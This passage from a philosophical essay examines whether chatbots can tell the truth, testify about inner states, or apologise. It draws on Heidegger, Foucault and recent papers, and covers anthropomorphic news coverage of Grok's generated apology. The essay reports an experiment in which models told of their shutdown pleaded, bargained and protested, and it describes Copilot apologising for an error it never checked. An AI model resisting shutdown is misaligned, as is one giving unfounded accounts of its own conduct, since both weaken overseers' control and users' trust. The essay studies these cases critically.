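5. So the withdrawal looks more like a convenient exception than like caution.

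Petruzella objects that people have decided in advance whether to believe chatbots' reports of inner states. If people dismiss a model's claims about feelings because it learned them from human texts, Petruzella says, they should dismiss its claims about history for the same reason. Petruzella doesn't claim that chatbots have inner states or that people should believe these reports.

This comparison fails because the two kinds of text carry information about different things. People who wrote about the Battle of Hastings drew on evidence about the battle, so what a model learns from their work has some connection to it. People who wrote about being bored or in love drew on their own experience, which at most gives a model information about people. The dialogues used to train OLMo 2 to deny having feelings came from developers who had not examined its states. These differences undermine the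 fourth step, because the subject of a claim can be relevant to whether we should believe it, just as it matters whether a witness was in the room.

Petruzella offers several replies to a similar objection. One is that people accept human reports of pain, which have no outside chain of evidence behind them either. But people's reports change in regular ways when their states change, which is the independent evidence that Šekrst asks for. Another is that the critic must say what would count as evidence in a machine's favour, since otherwise no discovery could ever change the verdict. Šekrst does say what would count. Researchers would have to identify an internal state by some means other than the model's reports, alter it while keeping the prompt the same, and find that the report changes to match. Jack Lindsey came close to this test in 2025, when he inserted the internal pattern for a known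 concept into Anthropic's models and checked whether they reported it. The best models did so about 20 per cent of the time under favourable conditions, with almost no false alarms. The result is not evidence about feelings, but it shows that a machine could pass a test like Šekrst's.

Petruzella also lists findings that should reduce confidence in a model's reports, such as arbitrary variation with small changes to the prompt. Šekrst found large shifts of this kind in OLMo 2. By Petruzella's standard, that is a reason to give OLMo 2's reports little weight, and it is based on examining the reports rather than dismissing them without examination.

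The different treatment is therefore justified, but people often apply it to the wrong statements. Some of what a chatbot says about itself can be checked. When ChatGPT claimed to be reading Amanda Guinzburg's essays, a record of what it had retrieved could have shown that the claim was false. A statement of uncertainty can also be informative if the model is usually wrong when it produces one. The value of a report about the system depends on whether anything connects it with the state it describes, which varies from one report to another.

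All three theories of testimony are compatible with this. A reductionist has a record of the chatbot's answers about capitals but no such record for its answers about feelings. An anti-reductionist has a specific reason for doubt once she learns how developers trained the chatbot to deny or affirm having feelings. An assurance theorist finds nobody who could vouch for either answer.

Petruzella's argument about denials is stronger. People who explain away "I enjoy this" as a product of training often accept "I have no feelings" at face value, though training shaped both. Petruzella adds that even a sincere denial can be wrong. Some patients with depersonalisation disorder report that they feel like automatons with no inner life, though they plainly still have experiences. Šekrst reaches the same conclusion from the training data. A chatbot's denial is not a good reason to think that chatbots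 have no feelings, though there may be other good reasons to think so.

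## Truth as unconcealment, and the argument that machines have no part in it

A philosopher who follows Martin Heidegger could accept all of this and still deny that a chatbot can tell anyone the truth. Heidegger (1889–1976) argued in *Being and Time* (1927) that a statement can match a fact only if the thing it is about has already shown itself to someone. He called this unconcealment, his translation of the Greek word *alētheia*. Several recent writers argue that nothing shows itself to a machine, so machines have no part in truth, however many of their sentences are correct.

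### The picture on the wall

In section 44 of the book, Heidegger starts from the traditional view that a judgement is true if it agrees with its object, and asks what kind of agreement this could be. The number 6 agrees with 16 − 10 because they are equal, but a sentence about a city neither equals the city nor resembles it. Corazzon's *Martin Heidegger on Aletheia (Truth) as Unconcealment* collects scholars' accounts of Heidegger on truth, including one in which Bernd Magnus reports Heidegger's complaint that philosophers had made no progress on this problem in over two thousand years.

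Heidegger's own answer uses the example of a woman with her back to the wall who says, correctly, that the picture behind her is hanging askew. When she turns round to check, she looks at the picture and finds it hanging as she said. She doesn't compare it with a sentence or an image in her mind. Her statement was about the picture from the start, and it is confirmed when the picture shows itself to be as she described.

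Something can show itself as a picture only to someone already familiar with pictures and walls. Heidegger's best-known illustration is a hammer. A carpenter usually picks it up to drive in nails, without first perceiving a wooden handle with a metal head and working out what it is for. The nails hold boards together, and the boards make a house for people to live in. Heidegger calls such a network of uses and purposes a world. He calls the kind of being that lives in one Dasein, a German word for existence that literally means "being there". If the hammer breaks or is too heavy, the carpenter may stop and look at it as an object with a certain weight and shape.

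Wrathall explains in *Heidegger and Unconcealment* that, on this view, people encounter things as what they are only within a world, and that worlds arise in history and can end. A starling can fly over Madrid every day without encountering it as a capital, because capitals exist only for beings who have governments and countries.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A statement is true if the thing is as the statement presents it.
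2. A statement can present a thing only if the thing is already accessible to someone.
3. A thing is accessible as a picture, a hammer or a capital only to someone with a world in which such things have a place.
4. So the correctness of statements depends on someone's uncovering things, and this depends on beings who have a world.

Someone who holds a plain correspondence theory could object that a fact can obtain whether or not anyone has access to it. Heidegger partly agrees, since he doesn't think the planets' motion depends on Dasein. But he thinks there can be no truth without Dasein. He says that before Newton discovered his laws, they were neither true nor false, even though the planets already moved as the laws describe.

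### Discourse, idle talk and enframing

Wrathall quotes a passage from *Being and Time* that names a person's mood, understanding and discourse as the three things that open up a world. Heidegger uses "discourse" (*Rede* in German) for something more basic than talk, its usual meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heidegger on Language* describes it as the system of meanings that people live in as they go about their business. Words attach to meanings that are already there. To someone walking through a building, for example, a door means "for going in and out", whether or not the word "door" occurs to them.

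Heidegger later doubted this order. In the margin of his copy he wrote "Untrue" beside a passage that bases words on such meanings, and added that language is not another storey built on top. In his later work he says that language itself opens up a world, though scholars dispute whether he means languages such as German or the background of meaning that makes them possible.

Idle talk, or *Gerede*, is talk that people pass along without going back to the thing it is about. It need not be false or malicious. Someone who calls a film overrated without having seen it, because everybody says so, is engaging in idle talk even if the film is overrated. Heidegger extends the idea to writing and to superficial reading. Commentators disagree about whether the problem is that speakers lack practical familiarity with what they discuss or that they think of it in the wrong basic terms. In either case,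 most people are "in untruth" much of the time, according to Dieter Lohmar's summary in Corazzon's collection.

In a 1953 lecture on technology, Heidegger used the term *Gestell*, or enframing, for the way things show up for people in a technological age, as stock ready for use. He called this stock the standing-reserve. In his example, a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine makes the river show up as a supplier of water power. People can come to see one another as stock too, as the phrase "human resources" suggests.

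### Whether unconcealment is a kind of truth

In the 1960s the German philosopher Ernst Tugendhat raised what became the standard objection to section 44. Heidegger says there that a true statement uncovers a thing just as it is in itself. Soon afterwards he drops that qualification and says that being true means uncovering. Tugendhat thought the qualification was essential. Suppose the picture is hanging straight and the woman says it is askew. Her statement still directs attention to the picture and presents it in a certain way. If that counts as uncovering, false statements uncover things too. If uncovering requires presenting the picture as it really is, the idea already includes the correctness it was meant to explain.

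Defenders reply that Heidegger was describing what allows a statement to be true or false. The woman can be right or wrong about the picture because she has a world with pictures in it, while a starling can be neither. This is a good reply, but it makes unconcealment a condition for both truth and falsehood, and most people wouldn't call such a condition "truth".

Heidegger came close to accepting this. In his 1964 lecture "The End of Philosophy and the Task of Thinking", he conceded that it had been inadequate and misleading to use the word "truth" for *alētheia*, meaning the openness in which things can appear. In *Heidegger*, Sheehan regrets that Heidegger used the German word for truth in this sense through much of his career, although *Being and Time* warns that translating *alētheia* as "truth" covers up what the Greeks meant.

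The Greek evidence is also disputed. *Alētheia* seems to combine *a-*, meaning "not", with a root that means escaping notice and also appears in *lēthē*, forgetfulness. Michael Inwood, another of the scholars in Corazzon's collection, says that this derivation is generally accepted. But the word could then describe either a thing that is not hidden or a person who does not hide anything, and in ordinary Greek it covered frankness and sincerity as well as truth. Heidegger had claimed that the Greeks first understood truth as unconcealment and that Plato began to replace this with correctness. The classicist Paul Friedländer objected in the 1950s that the word already concerned speaking correctly in Homer. He later withdrew his doubts about the derivation but not about the history, and in the 1964 lecture Heidegger gave up the claim that this change had happened.

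The history of a word would not settle the matter anyway. "Disaster" comes from a word for an unlucky star, but people who call a flood a disaster today are not making a claim about the stars.

These difficulties affect any argument about machines that uses the idea. If a chatbot takes no part in unconcealment, it doesn't follow that its sentence about Madrid is false, because unconcealment is a condition for falsehood as well as truth. It could follow that the sentence is neither true nor false, but only if being true or false requires a sentence to be produced by something with a world, and not just to use words that people with a world have given a meaning.

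### What a speaker puts at stake

The philosophers Bun-Sun Kim and Hongjoon Jo combine Heidegger with Michel Foucault, the French philosopher and historian. They set out their case in a 2024 paper, *Why Can't Artificial Language Contain the Truth?*, and later in an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas. Kim and Jo, in *AI is incapable of telling the truth*, the later essay, argue along these lines:

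1. People speak truthfully because their finite, mortal existence is at stake in what they say.
2. Only a being that can feel anxiety, has a conscience and will die has an existence to put at stake.
3. An AI system has no body, anxiety or conscience, so it risks nothing by what it outputs.
4. Having no self to reveal, it can only recombine the idle talk of the internet into plausible text.
5. So artificial language cannot contain truth in the way that human language does.

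The third premise is fairly safe for present chatbots. Developers can retrain or withdraw a model, but, as Butlin and Viebahn suggested in their argument about sanctions, it is doubtful that this is bad for the model. The problem is what it means for someone's existence to be at stake.

In Heidegger's broad sense, people's existence is always at stake because they have to decide how to live and will one day die. This is as true of a liar or a gossip as of an honest witness, so it can't explain what makes some speech truthful. In a narrower sense, a speaker's existence is at stake only if she could suffer for what she says. That distinguishes some truthful speech, but a guide who tells a tourist that Madrid is the capital of Spain usually risks nothing.

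In lectures at Berkeley in 1983, Foucault analysed a kind of speech that is risky in this narrower sense, *parrhesia*, a Greek word for frank or fearless speech. A person who uses parrhesia says openly what she believes and knows to be true. She takes a risk by saying it, usually because she is criticising someone more powerful. She could keep silent but feels a duty to speak. His examples include a philosopher who tells a tyrant that tyranny is unjust, and someone who risks a friend's anger by telling him that he is doing wrong.

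Foucault also described people who tell the truth without parrhesia. A grammar teacher teaches children true things that she believes, but she takes no risk. A king can't use parrhesia because he has nobody to fear, and a criminal can't use it when his judges force him to confess. The table compares two speakers with a chatbot, which may not count as a speaker.

| Condition | A philosopher criticising a tyrant | A grammar teacher | A chatbot outputting "Madrid is the capital of Spain" |
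|---|---|---|---|
| Says openly what she thinks | Yes | Yes | Only if it has thoughts to express |
| Believes it and knows it | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Runs a risk by saying it | Yes | No | No |
| Criticises someone more powerful | Yes | No | No |
| Could keep silent, but speaks from duty | Yes | Perhaps | No |

Very little ordinary truth-telling meets all five conditions. Train announcements, recipes, school lessons and most conversations fail at least two of them. This would not have troubled Foucault, because he was studying who may tell the truth, with what consequences, and how this shapes a person, not defining true sentences. *Foucault's "fearless speech" and the transformation and mentoring of medical students* uses parrhesia in the same spirit, to bring ethics back into medical knowledge in a field influenced by careers, regulators and drug companies.

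A chatbot cannot be a parrhesiast, someone who tells the truth at personal risk. If a dissident publishes a chatbot's criticism of a dictator, the dissident takes the risk. This is a real difference between machines and courageous people, but it doesn't show that chatbots can't tell the truth, since a grammar teacher tells her pupils the truth every day without taking such a risk.

Kim and Jo have a better case in their own example, pain. A doctor can define pain with a standard description, but a patient wouldn't accept it as the whole truth about her pain. She describes it in her own words and allows that other people's pain may or may not be like hers. Kim and Jo doubt that artificial language can leave room for sympathy in this way. A chatbot could output "Your pain may not be like other people's", and this would be true, but the chatbot wouldn't be speaking from pain of its own, as the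 patient is.

This supports a distinction between statements that draw on the speaker's own life and statements that anyone can make equally well, such as naming the capital of Spain. Kim and Jo conclude that artificial language lacks truth "in the way that human language does", and their argument gives some support to that. The title of their essay leaves out the qualification, and the argument doesn't show that a machine's sentences can't be true.

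### Art and enframing

In the 1930s Heidegger extended his account of truth to art. He claimed that Van Gogh's painting of worn shoes does more than depict the shoes accurately, because it also lets a viewer see a peasant woman's world, with its long days in the fields and its worries about bread. A Greek temple depicts nothing, yet he thought it could open up the world of a people.

Anam (2025), in *The Relationship between Truth and Art in Martin Heidegger's Thought*, uses this account to criticize chatbots, which he calls the height of enframing because they reduce language and creativity to operations on data. He argues that things can come out of concealment only for a being that is finite and cares about its own existence. Since a chatbot is not finite and has no such care, he says, its poems and stories imitate art without revealing anything. He also draws on Islamic thought, which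 distinguishes a thing's outward form (*zahir*) from its inner reality (*batin*), and says that machine output has only the outward form.

Anam considers the objection that a chatbot might develop its own authenticity through long conversations with a person. He replies that it would only be adapting to its user, like a mirror. Authenticity in Heidegger's sense comes from facing one's own death, which a chatbot can't do.

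Most of this is plausible as a reading of Heidegger, but the claim about enframing proves less than Anam suggests. Enframing is itself a way in which things show themselves, and Anam calls it a hostile mode of revealing. A forester who sees a wood only as timber overlooks a great deal, but he may be right that it will yield 5,000 planks. If chatbots lead people to treat language as a resource, that may be a serious loss, but the chatbots' sentences can still be correct. Heidegger also counts power stations and radio broadcasts as part of enframing, but a weather report on the radio can still be true.

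The argument about art has another weakness. Heidegger wrote that in great art the artist is unimportant compared with the work. If it is the work that opens up the world, it isn't obvious that a machine-made work could never do so. Heidegger did think that art needs people to create it and people to preserve it, so he would probably have sided with Anam. But a reader who is moved by a machine-made poem is preserving it, and it takes a further argument to show that the lack of a human creator stops the poem from opening up the world.

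Van Gogh's painting of shoes also shows how far this kind of truth can be from correctness. The art historian Meyer Schapiro argued in 1968 that the shoes were probably Van Gogh's own and that he was living in a city when he painted them. If so, Heidegger was wrong to think they belonged to a peasant. His admirers can reply that the painting still revealed a peasant's world, but this would mean that a work can reveal a world to a viewer who is mistaken about what it depicts. Anyone who wants to know the capital of Spain needs correctness, which rules out such mistakes.

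### Experiencing something as true

Burghardt (2024), in *AI Text Generators and the Truth Paradigm*, distinguishes four levels of truth and holds that a chatbot reaches only one, which is still more than Anam grants. The table applies her abstract terms to the Madrid reply.

| Level | What it means | In the Madrid reply |
|---|---|---|
| Truth content | The statement corresponds to the facts | Present |
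| Factuality | The truth really is a truth, which people realise in looking back on it | Comes in only when someone experiences the reply as true |
| Truth-experience | Someone experiences the statement as true | Possible for the user, impossible for the chatbot |
| Occurrence-character | The truth happens to someone, as an event that is more than information | The user meets with it, and may credit the chatbot with it |

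Burghardt argues that a chatbot consists of mere information and cannot experience anything. It therefore can't experience its own sentence as true, and without that experience it can't claim that the sentence is true. It can't lie either, because a liar speaks against her own experience of what is true.

Burghardt uses this to criticise a debate in German newspapers after the launch of ChatGPT. Commentators who blamed false output on faulty data implied that better data would produce a system that reliably told the truth. Others concluded that a system which could state truths but stated falsehoods must be lying. Burghardt thinks both sides reduced truth to checkable information. Better data can increase the share of correct sentences, but in her view it cannot turn information into experience.

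Burghardt's account of the reader is more original. When a reply strikes users as true, they credit the chatbot with making a claim, although only they have experienced anything. She draws here on the theologian Lukas Ohly, who says that this experience leads people to attribute subjectivity to computers. This could explain why a false reply feels like a lie, since users feel that the machine has failed to honour a claim to truth that they made on its behalf.

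The account is less convincing where Burghardt says that truth reduced to truth content can never be "actual truth". People often experience falsehoods as true. A reader of ChatGPT's story about John Major and the pond, for example, might have pictured the photographers and found it true to life. And the remark that a baby will be a girl can be true before anyone has experienced it as true. So experiencing a statement as true is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to be true, unless "true" has a special sense.

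Burghardt also gives two largely unrelated reasons for distrusting chatbots: they make no claim to truth, and their statements don't reliably match the facts. A calculator makes no claim to truth either, but people trust it because it is hardly ever wrong. Better training can reduce unreliability, which is the fault that matters to a user who wants to know a country's capital.

### Whether a missing world explains false output

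A user might never notice that a chatbot, having no world, can't experience its sentences. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, argue that having no world also has visible effects. They start with how a model adjusts each token's row of numbers according to the surrounding tokens. This gives each word a significance that depends on other words, somewhat as a hammer has its significance through nails, boards and houses. They think this explains why chatbots are so fluent. But they call the result "flat", because tokens relate only to other tokens, and people's sense of time, mood and practical concern doesn't shape these relations.

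Ackermann and Emanuilov's main example is a prompt which says that Aristotle learned important lessons from Galileo and asks how this influenced his philosophy. Aristotle died nearly 1,900 years before Galileo was born, but a model may answer as if the premise were true, because the two names often occur near the same words about astronomy. Ackermann and Emanuilov say that a person's grasp of time rules out such a story from the start, while a model may produce it even though it gives the right dates when asked for them directly.

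They distinguish two kinds of error. In ontological hallucination, the text violates something basic about human life, such as the order of time or the use of objects. In one of their GPT-4 examples, a man who has forgotten his umbrella reaches for sunscreen because the forecast is for heavy rain. In residual reasoning hallucination, the model repeats patterns of human reasoning where they don't fit. It may correctly output that heat melts ice but fail to connect coffee spilled on a remote control with a television that won't turn on. They predict that errors will cluster in tasks that depend on time, mood, the use of things or a historical setting, and propose tests for each.

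This claim is more useful than most in this area because it could turn out to be wrong. Their evidence for it is thin, consisting of seven short GPT-4 outputs, one for each theme. In one, the model states that Marie Curie discovered nuclear fission in 1950, though she died in 1934. Single outputs can't show whether errors cluster around these themes or occur just as often elsewhere.

The Aristotle example also has a simpler explanation. A person can have a sense of time without knowing when Galileo lived, so a student who didn't know the dates might accept the story too. A model that has the dates but doesn't use them has failed to apply information, which people also do. Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that current leading models are less likely to make this mistake. They attribute this to "scaffolding", meaning later training and added tools that filter errors without changing the model's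 basic nature. This risks counting every error as evidence for the theory and every success as scaffolding. They partly avoid the problem by suggesting that researchers test models without such additions.

They also say that a model cannot decline to answer, since it must always produce another token. But "I don't know" is itself a sequence of tokens, and whether a model produces it depends a good deal on how its developers score the answers.

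In their one larger experiment, Ackermann and Emanuilov told 12 models that they were about to be shut down, with ten trials in each of three conditions. The statement appeared alone, after an invented history of reasoning, or with a reminder that the model had no self or goals. The invented history increased pleading, bargaining and protest in ten of the 12 models, and the reminder reduced them in most. They conclude that the models were reproducing the way people write about survival. That is probably right, but anyone who thinks a model's output depends on its prompt would predict the same result, so the experiment doesn't favour an explanation based on the models' lack of a world.

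Zhang (2024), in *Should We Fear Large Language Models?*, uses the same parts of Heidegger to describe what models can do. Zhang treats a person's verbal knowledge as a network of links between things. Some links concern use, as when a hammer drives nails, and others concern properties, as when a hammer has a heavy head. The links vary with the situation, which conditional probability can express:

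P(prying | taking furniture apart) > P(prying)

Suppose a carpenter uses a hammer 100 times, ten of them for prying. Twelve of the 100 uses occur while she is taking furniture apart, and eight of those are for prying. The overall probability of prying is 0.10, but it rises to 8/12, or about 0.67, once we know she is taking furniture apart. A language model learns the same sort of pattern from words, so Zhang regards it as a digital counterpart of verbal knowledge.

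Zhang then uses Heidegger's unconcealment to set out a plan of reasoning with two inputs: what a person already knows, which guides her attention, and a new observation of the thing itself. Zhang concludes that language models are good at applying existing knowledge directly, but lack the practical know-how and observation that people also use. The models resemble what Heidegger calls "the they", the anonymous public whose opinions everyone repeats, though Zhang notes that the models also pick up less common views.

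Zhang's estimate that models had no genuine creative reasoning dates from early 2024 and is a poor guide to current systems. But Zhang's general approach has an advantage over Anam's because it breaks "having a world" into parts, and a system can have some of these and lack others. A model with a camera and a robot arm would be missing less than a text-only model, whereas for Anam both lack Dasein and the difference hardly matters. Zhang also holds that every description in words, including a human's, picks out some features of a thing and leaves others hidden.

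### What a reader can uncover

Heidegger's example of the picture can be used to test his followers' claim about machines. Suppose the woman's phone is on a stand facing her, and a chatbot with access to its camera produces the sentence "The picture behind you is hanging askew." She turns round and sees that it is. She confirms the sentence just as she would have confirmed her own, by looking at the picture. But in Heidegger's example the speaker already has the picture in mind before she turns, while on his view the phone has nothing in mind. So nobody uncovered the picture by producing the sentence, but the sentence led her to uncover it.

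Instruments have always done this. In January 1610 Jupiter's moons showed themselves to Galileo through a telescope, though the telescope had no world. Books do it too, though a book normally has an author who had a world. The Madrid sentence has no such author, but its history leads back to people. Spaniards made Madrid the capital, lived with the fact and wrote about it, and developers trained the model on such writing.

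Lohmar explains that, in Heidegger's account, a statement people pass on becomes something like a tool that anyone can pick up, yet it still preserves the uncovering behind it. A later speaker or reader can therefore go back to the thing it describes and check. Heidegger was thinking of hearsay between people, but the idea seems to apply equally well to text that has passed through a machine.

It also separates the Madrid reply from DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays. The dates in those replies didn't come from anyone's discovery of Kalai's birthday, so they preserved nothing. A Heideggerian can therefore distinguish good output from bad without saying that the machine has a world. Reynolds draws a similar distinction between texts that carry the effects of past corrections and texts that don't.

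The correspondence theory and Heidegger's account agree about Madrid, but they may disagree about a sentence describing something nobody has yet discovered. Suppose a chatbot outputs that a certain compound melts at 143°C before any chemist has made it, and the figure is right. On the correspondence theory, the sentence is already true. If Heidegger would treat it as he treated Newton's laws, it becomes true only when someone makes the compound and watches it melt. After that, the two views agree.

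Some readers of the later Heidegger might give machines a larger role. He wrote that language speaks, and that people speak only by responding to it. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel likewise criticise discussions of ChatGPT for assuming that humans fully control the language they use. If what people say comes largely from language itself, it seems less strange that a program's output could too. But by "language" Heidegger usually means the background that gives things their significance, and he says that its essence can't be anything linguistic. A model trained on sentences has the products of that background. Whether it has any of the background depends on how closely sentences and the background are connected, and Heidegger scholars disagree about that.

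How a chatbot's sentence affects its reader depends largely on what the reader does next. A student who reads that Madrid is the capital and copies it into an essay is engaging in idle talk, though no more than if she had copied it from a friend. Another student might ask why a town in the middle of the country became the capital, then read about Philip II, who moved his court there in 1561. Law & Liberty's *ChatGPT and the Promise of Authenticity* suggests that the rise of such technology could revive authentic discourse, as opposed to the idle talk so common today.

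Kim and Jo fear the opposite, an endless loop in which people hand their communication over to machines that imitate what people have already said. This could happen gradually. A travel writer describes a street in Madrid from a chatbot's reply without going there, a developer trains the next model on her article, and another writer relies on that model. Each sentence might still be true if the street hasn't changed, but none of the three has been there to see whether, for example, a café has closed.

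## How human terms for chatbots shape the question

When a newspaper reports that a chatbot "confirmed" something, readers will usually assume that somebody has checked, because the verb normally describes a person who has looked into the matter. Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to things that aren't human, is usually harmless, as when a driver complains that her car doesn't want to start. It causes more trouble with chatbots because people disagree about which human terms are literally correct. A user who writes "ChatGPT told me that Madrid is the capital of Spain" has taken a side on whether a chatbot can tell anyone anything, probably without meaning to.

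### Words about a system and words from a system

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes anthropomorphism "by description" from anthropomorphism by design. A journalist who writes that a chatbot apologised is describing it in human terms, while the developers who trained it to output "I'm sorry" have built a human-like feature into it. Different people are responsible for the two, but the design encourages the description, since a journalist who sees "I'm sorry" on the screen will naturally write "apologised".

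Inie and colleagues sort descriptions of AI systems into four overlapping kinds. Some describe a system as a thinker that knows, believes or decides, and others as an agent that monitors or chooses. A third kind borrows from biology, as "neural network" does, and a fourth describes the system as a communicator that people ask things and that tells them things. These descriptions differ in what they imply about a system. Hardly anyone concludes from "neural network" that a program can be sorry, but "tells" bears directly on whether a user can take a chatbot's word.

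DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, studied the text that systems produce. They collected 395 outputs from 50 sources, mostly news articles and social media posts, in which someone had described a system as human-like or harmful. At least two researchers annotated each output, and the team grouped the annotations into 19 types of expression. They also suggest checking any output for signs of inner states, a social position, a body or physical life, independent decisions, and skill in communication.

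The table gives examples of five of the types. The last column shows whether anyone could find out if the sentence was true, and is not part of the taxonomy.

| Type of expression | Example | System | Could anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, including memory | "I will remember this conversation in a few months" | Claude 3 | Yes, by asking again in a few months |
| Self-assessment | "My previous response was an error on my part" | Meta AI | Yes, at least whether the response was wrong |
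| Embodiment | Incense is "really a pleasure to experience" | Google's Bard | Yes, if it means that Bard has smelled incense, which it can't have done |
| Relationships | "I'm your personal AI companion" | Replika | It depends on what counts as a companion |
| Vulnerability | "I hope they won't. I fear they will." | Microsoft's Bing Chat | There is no agreed test |

A human-like expression can therefore be true, false or impossible to check, and its tone doesn't show which. The sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" contains almost no such expressions. "I'm fairly sure that it's Madrid, but I might be wrong" contains several, and it may be the more useful reply if the model is often wrong when it produces those words. DeVrio and colleagues note that hedges can stop people from relying too heavily on a doubtful answer, but that they also make a system look like a good judge of its own limits.

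The researchers annotated generously because people differ in what seems human to them. They did not measure how the expressions affect readers, and they chose outputs that somebody had already found human-like or harmful, so their collection can't show how common such expressions are.

Some of this language would be hard to avoid, but chatbots could probably do without "I". The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, interviewed in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026), is more pessimistic. She says that most training text is in the first person, so a chatbot without "I" would have to be trained on encyclopedias. But Šekrst found that OLMo 2 learned to write as an AI mainly from the example dialogues in post-training. Developers choose those dialogues and could presumably choose ones that avoid "I".

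### Grok's apology

In January 2026 news organisations around the world reported that people had used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to generate sexualised images of women and girls without their consent. Reuters asked xAI for comment and received its usual reply to journalists, "legacy media lies." Its reporters also saw a post from Grok's account on X. The post expressed deep regret for an image of two young girls that Grok had generated on 28 December, called this a failure in safeguards, and said xAI was reviewing the matter.

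Ball explains that Grok generated the post after a user asked it for a "heartfelt apology". xAI had not issued the apology, but Reuters treated it as a company statement in its story and headline, and later amended both. Other outlets adapted the story, and their wording gave readers different ideas about who had acted and what they knew.

| Wording | Who seems to have acted | What they would have needed to know |
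|---|---|---|
| Grok "apologizes" (*Newsweek*) | The chatbot | That it had generated the image, and that this was wrong |
| Grok "is fixing" lapses in its safeguards (CNBC) | The chatbot | What had failed, and how to repair it |
| xAI "says it is working" on its systems (*The Guardian*) | The company | What its own staff had found and were doing |

"Says" introduced a new error in the *Guardian* line by attributing Grok's output to the company, though it seems the most careful of these verbs because reporters use it when they don't want to vouch for a claim themselves. The line treats Grok's account as a press office rather than treating Grok as a person. Ball thinks journalists made roughly this mistake, since they were expecting an official statement and saw something that looked like one. So anthropomorphism explains only some of the bad reporting, and the rest came from not asking how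 the text was produced.

Ball says that the post contained no information, because Grok can't investigate anything. Some of its sentences may still have been true; for example, xAI may well have been reviewing its safeguards. But the post clearly depended on the user's request, and nothing suggests that it also depended on what xAI was doing. If the user had asked for a defiant refusal to apologise, Grok might well have written one, even though the facts about xAI would have been the same.

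The writer Parker Molloy, who gathered the headlines, called this kind of framing a gift to companies that would rather not answer for their products. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more general warning from the philosopher Adriana Placani that treating AI systems like people can distort judgements about responsibility, and that companies might then blame their AI "agents" for failures. In Grok's case, readers of the first headline would have thought that someone had apologised, but the company, the only party in a position to do so, had sent only three words about the media.

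Lawyers for two publishers appeared to make a related mistake when they wrote, in a complaint against Google, that its chatbot Gemini had "confirmed" that its training data included N. K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season*. A novelist's admission that she has read a book is good evidence that she has. Gemini has no access to its old training texts, so its output about them is much weaker evidence. The law firm replied that it relied on Gemini's word-for-word reproduction of passages from the books. That is better evidence, and it doesn't require anyone to rely on Gemini's statements about its training data, since the lawyers can compare the output with the printed page.

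### Why a chatbot's apology fails

In *Chatbot apologies* (2025), the philosophers Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue that chatbots can't apologise in any sense that matters. In one of their examples, a user began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by typing that an answer from the other day had been wrong and had cost him $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and understood how frustrating this could be, and added, "Your trust is important to me". It gave no sign of having checked whether the earlier answer existed.

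Magnus and colleagues compare such replies with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind. Smith lists twelve features. The person who apologises gets the facts right, accepts responsibility and is in fact responsible. She regrets what she did unconditionally, addresses the victim, commits herself to not doing it again, and has the appropriate intentions and feelings. At the other extreme is a rote apology, such as a bank's recorded message about the delay in answering a call. Copilot's reply reads more like a categorical apology, but Magnus and colleagues think it has hardly more weight than a rote one.

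Smith's list can't settle the matter because he treats it as an ideal, and a colleague's grudging apology is still an apology even if it falls well short of that ideal. Magnus and colleagues therefore add three arguments.

Saying "I apologise" performs an act, as an umpire does when he calls a player out, and apologising requires attitudes about oneself. A chatbot outputs "I apologise" because its training text contains many such sentences, but repeating other people's first-person sentences doesn't give it first-person beliefs. A person who hears someone else say "I am angry" concludes that the speaker is angry, not that she is angry herself. Children also learn to apologise by copying adults, but they come to connect the words with their own regret, and nobody has shown that anything similar happens in a chatbot.

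Magnus and colleagues also respond to a possible defence based on Mallory's account of make-believe. A user who pretends that a chatbot has told her about Madrid can learn something about Spain, but if she pretends that it has apologised, she only learns more about the pretence. They allow, however, that a chatbot's apologies would carry information about how serious an error was if it apologised more profusely for worse errors and declined to apologise when it had made none.

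Their remaining argument seems the strongest because it depends least on what goes on inside the model. An apology helps repair a relationship because the person who makes it can be held to it. Copilot's sentence about making things right resembles a promise, but unless the software saves the conversation, the system will have no record of that promise in the next one. Even if later answers improve, they won't improve because of a decision the apology expressed. The company, by contrast, can correct the product, refund the $130 and apologise.

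Grok's post fails as an apology even more clearly than Copilot's reply. It was addressed to the "Community", not to the girls, and was written at the request of someone who wanted to see an apology. The only commitment it made was on behalf of xAI, and the company had not agreed to it.

Magnus and colleagues note that Frankfurt's term "bullshit" doesn't strictly fit a chatbot's apology, because an apology is sincere or insincere, not true or false. That is right about the act of apologising, but apologies usually also contain statements of fact, such as the claim that xAI is reviewing its safeguards. These can mislead a reader even if she knows that a machine can't be sorry.

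Developers still have a reason to keep the apologies, since *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study all three philosophers also worked on, reports that users prefer chatbot apologies that offer an explanation and express empathy. A correct explanation can help a user avoid the same problem, but the empathy is more likely to mislead her about what she is dealing with.

### Names for false output

Computer scientists worried about human terms long before chatbots became popular. In his 1976 essay "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", Drew McDermott warned colleagues about the names they gave to parts of their programs. A researcher who calls a procedure "UNDERSTAND" may persuade himself that it understands something. McDermott suggested that the researcher call it "G0034" instead and see whether he could still convince anyone that it understands.

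Edsger Dijkstra complained in a 1985 talk about a speaker who had described one part of a computer network as a "guy" who wants to talk to another "guy". He thought such language led programmers to put themselves in the machine's place and follow its steps one by one, which he considered a poor way to design programs and a cause of errors. Both men worried about how experts fool themselves, whereas most recent critics worry about the public.

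In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) apply this kind of criticism to the words used for a chatbot's false statements. They hold that a metaphor should help people understand one thing through another that they know better. It can fail because the two things are too different, because nobody can work out which parts correspond, or because the supposedly familiar thing is itself unclear.

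The table applies each word to DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, listing what the word requires of a person and what it would suggest about the model. Pantsar and Fabry discuss lying only as a contrast to bullshit, so the row on lying uses the usual philosophical definition.

| Word | What it presupposes in a person | What it suggests about the birthday |
|---|---|---|
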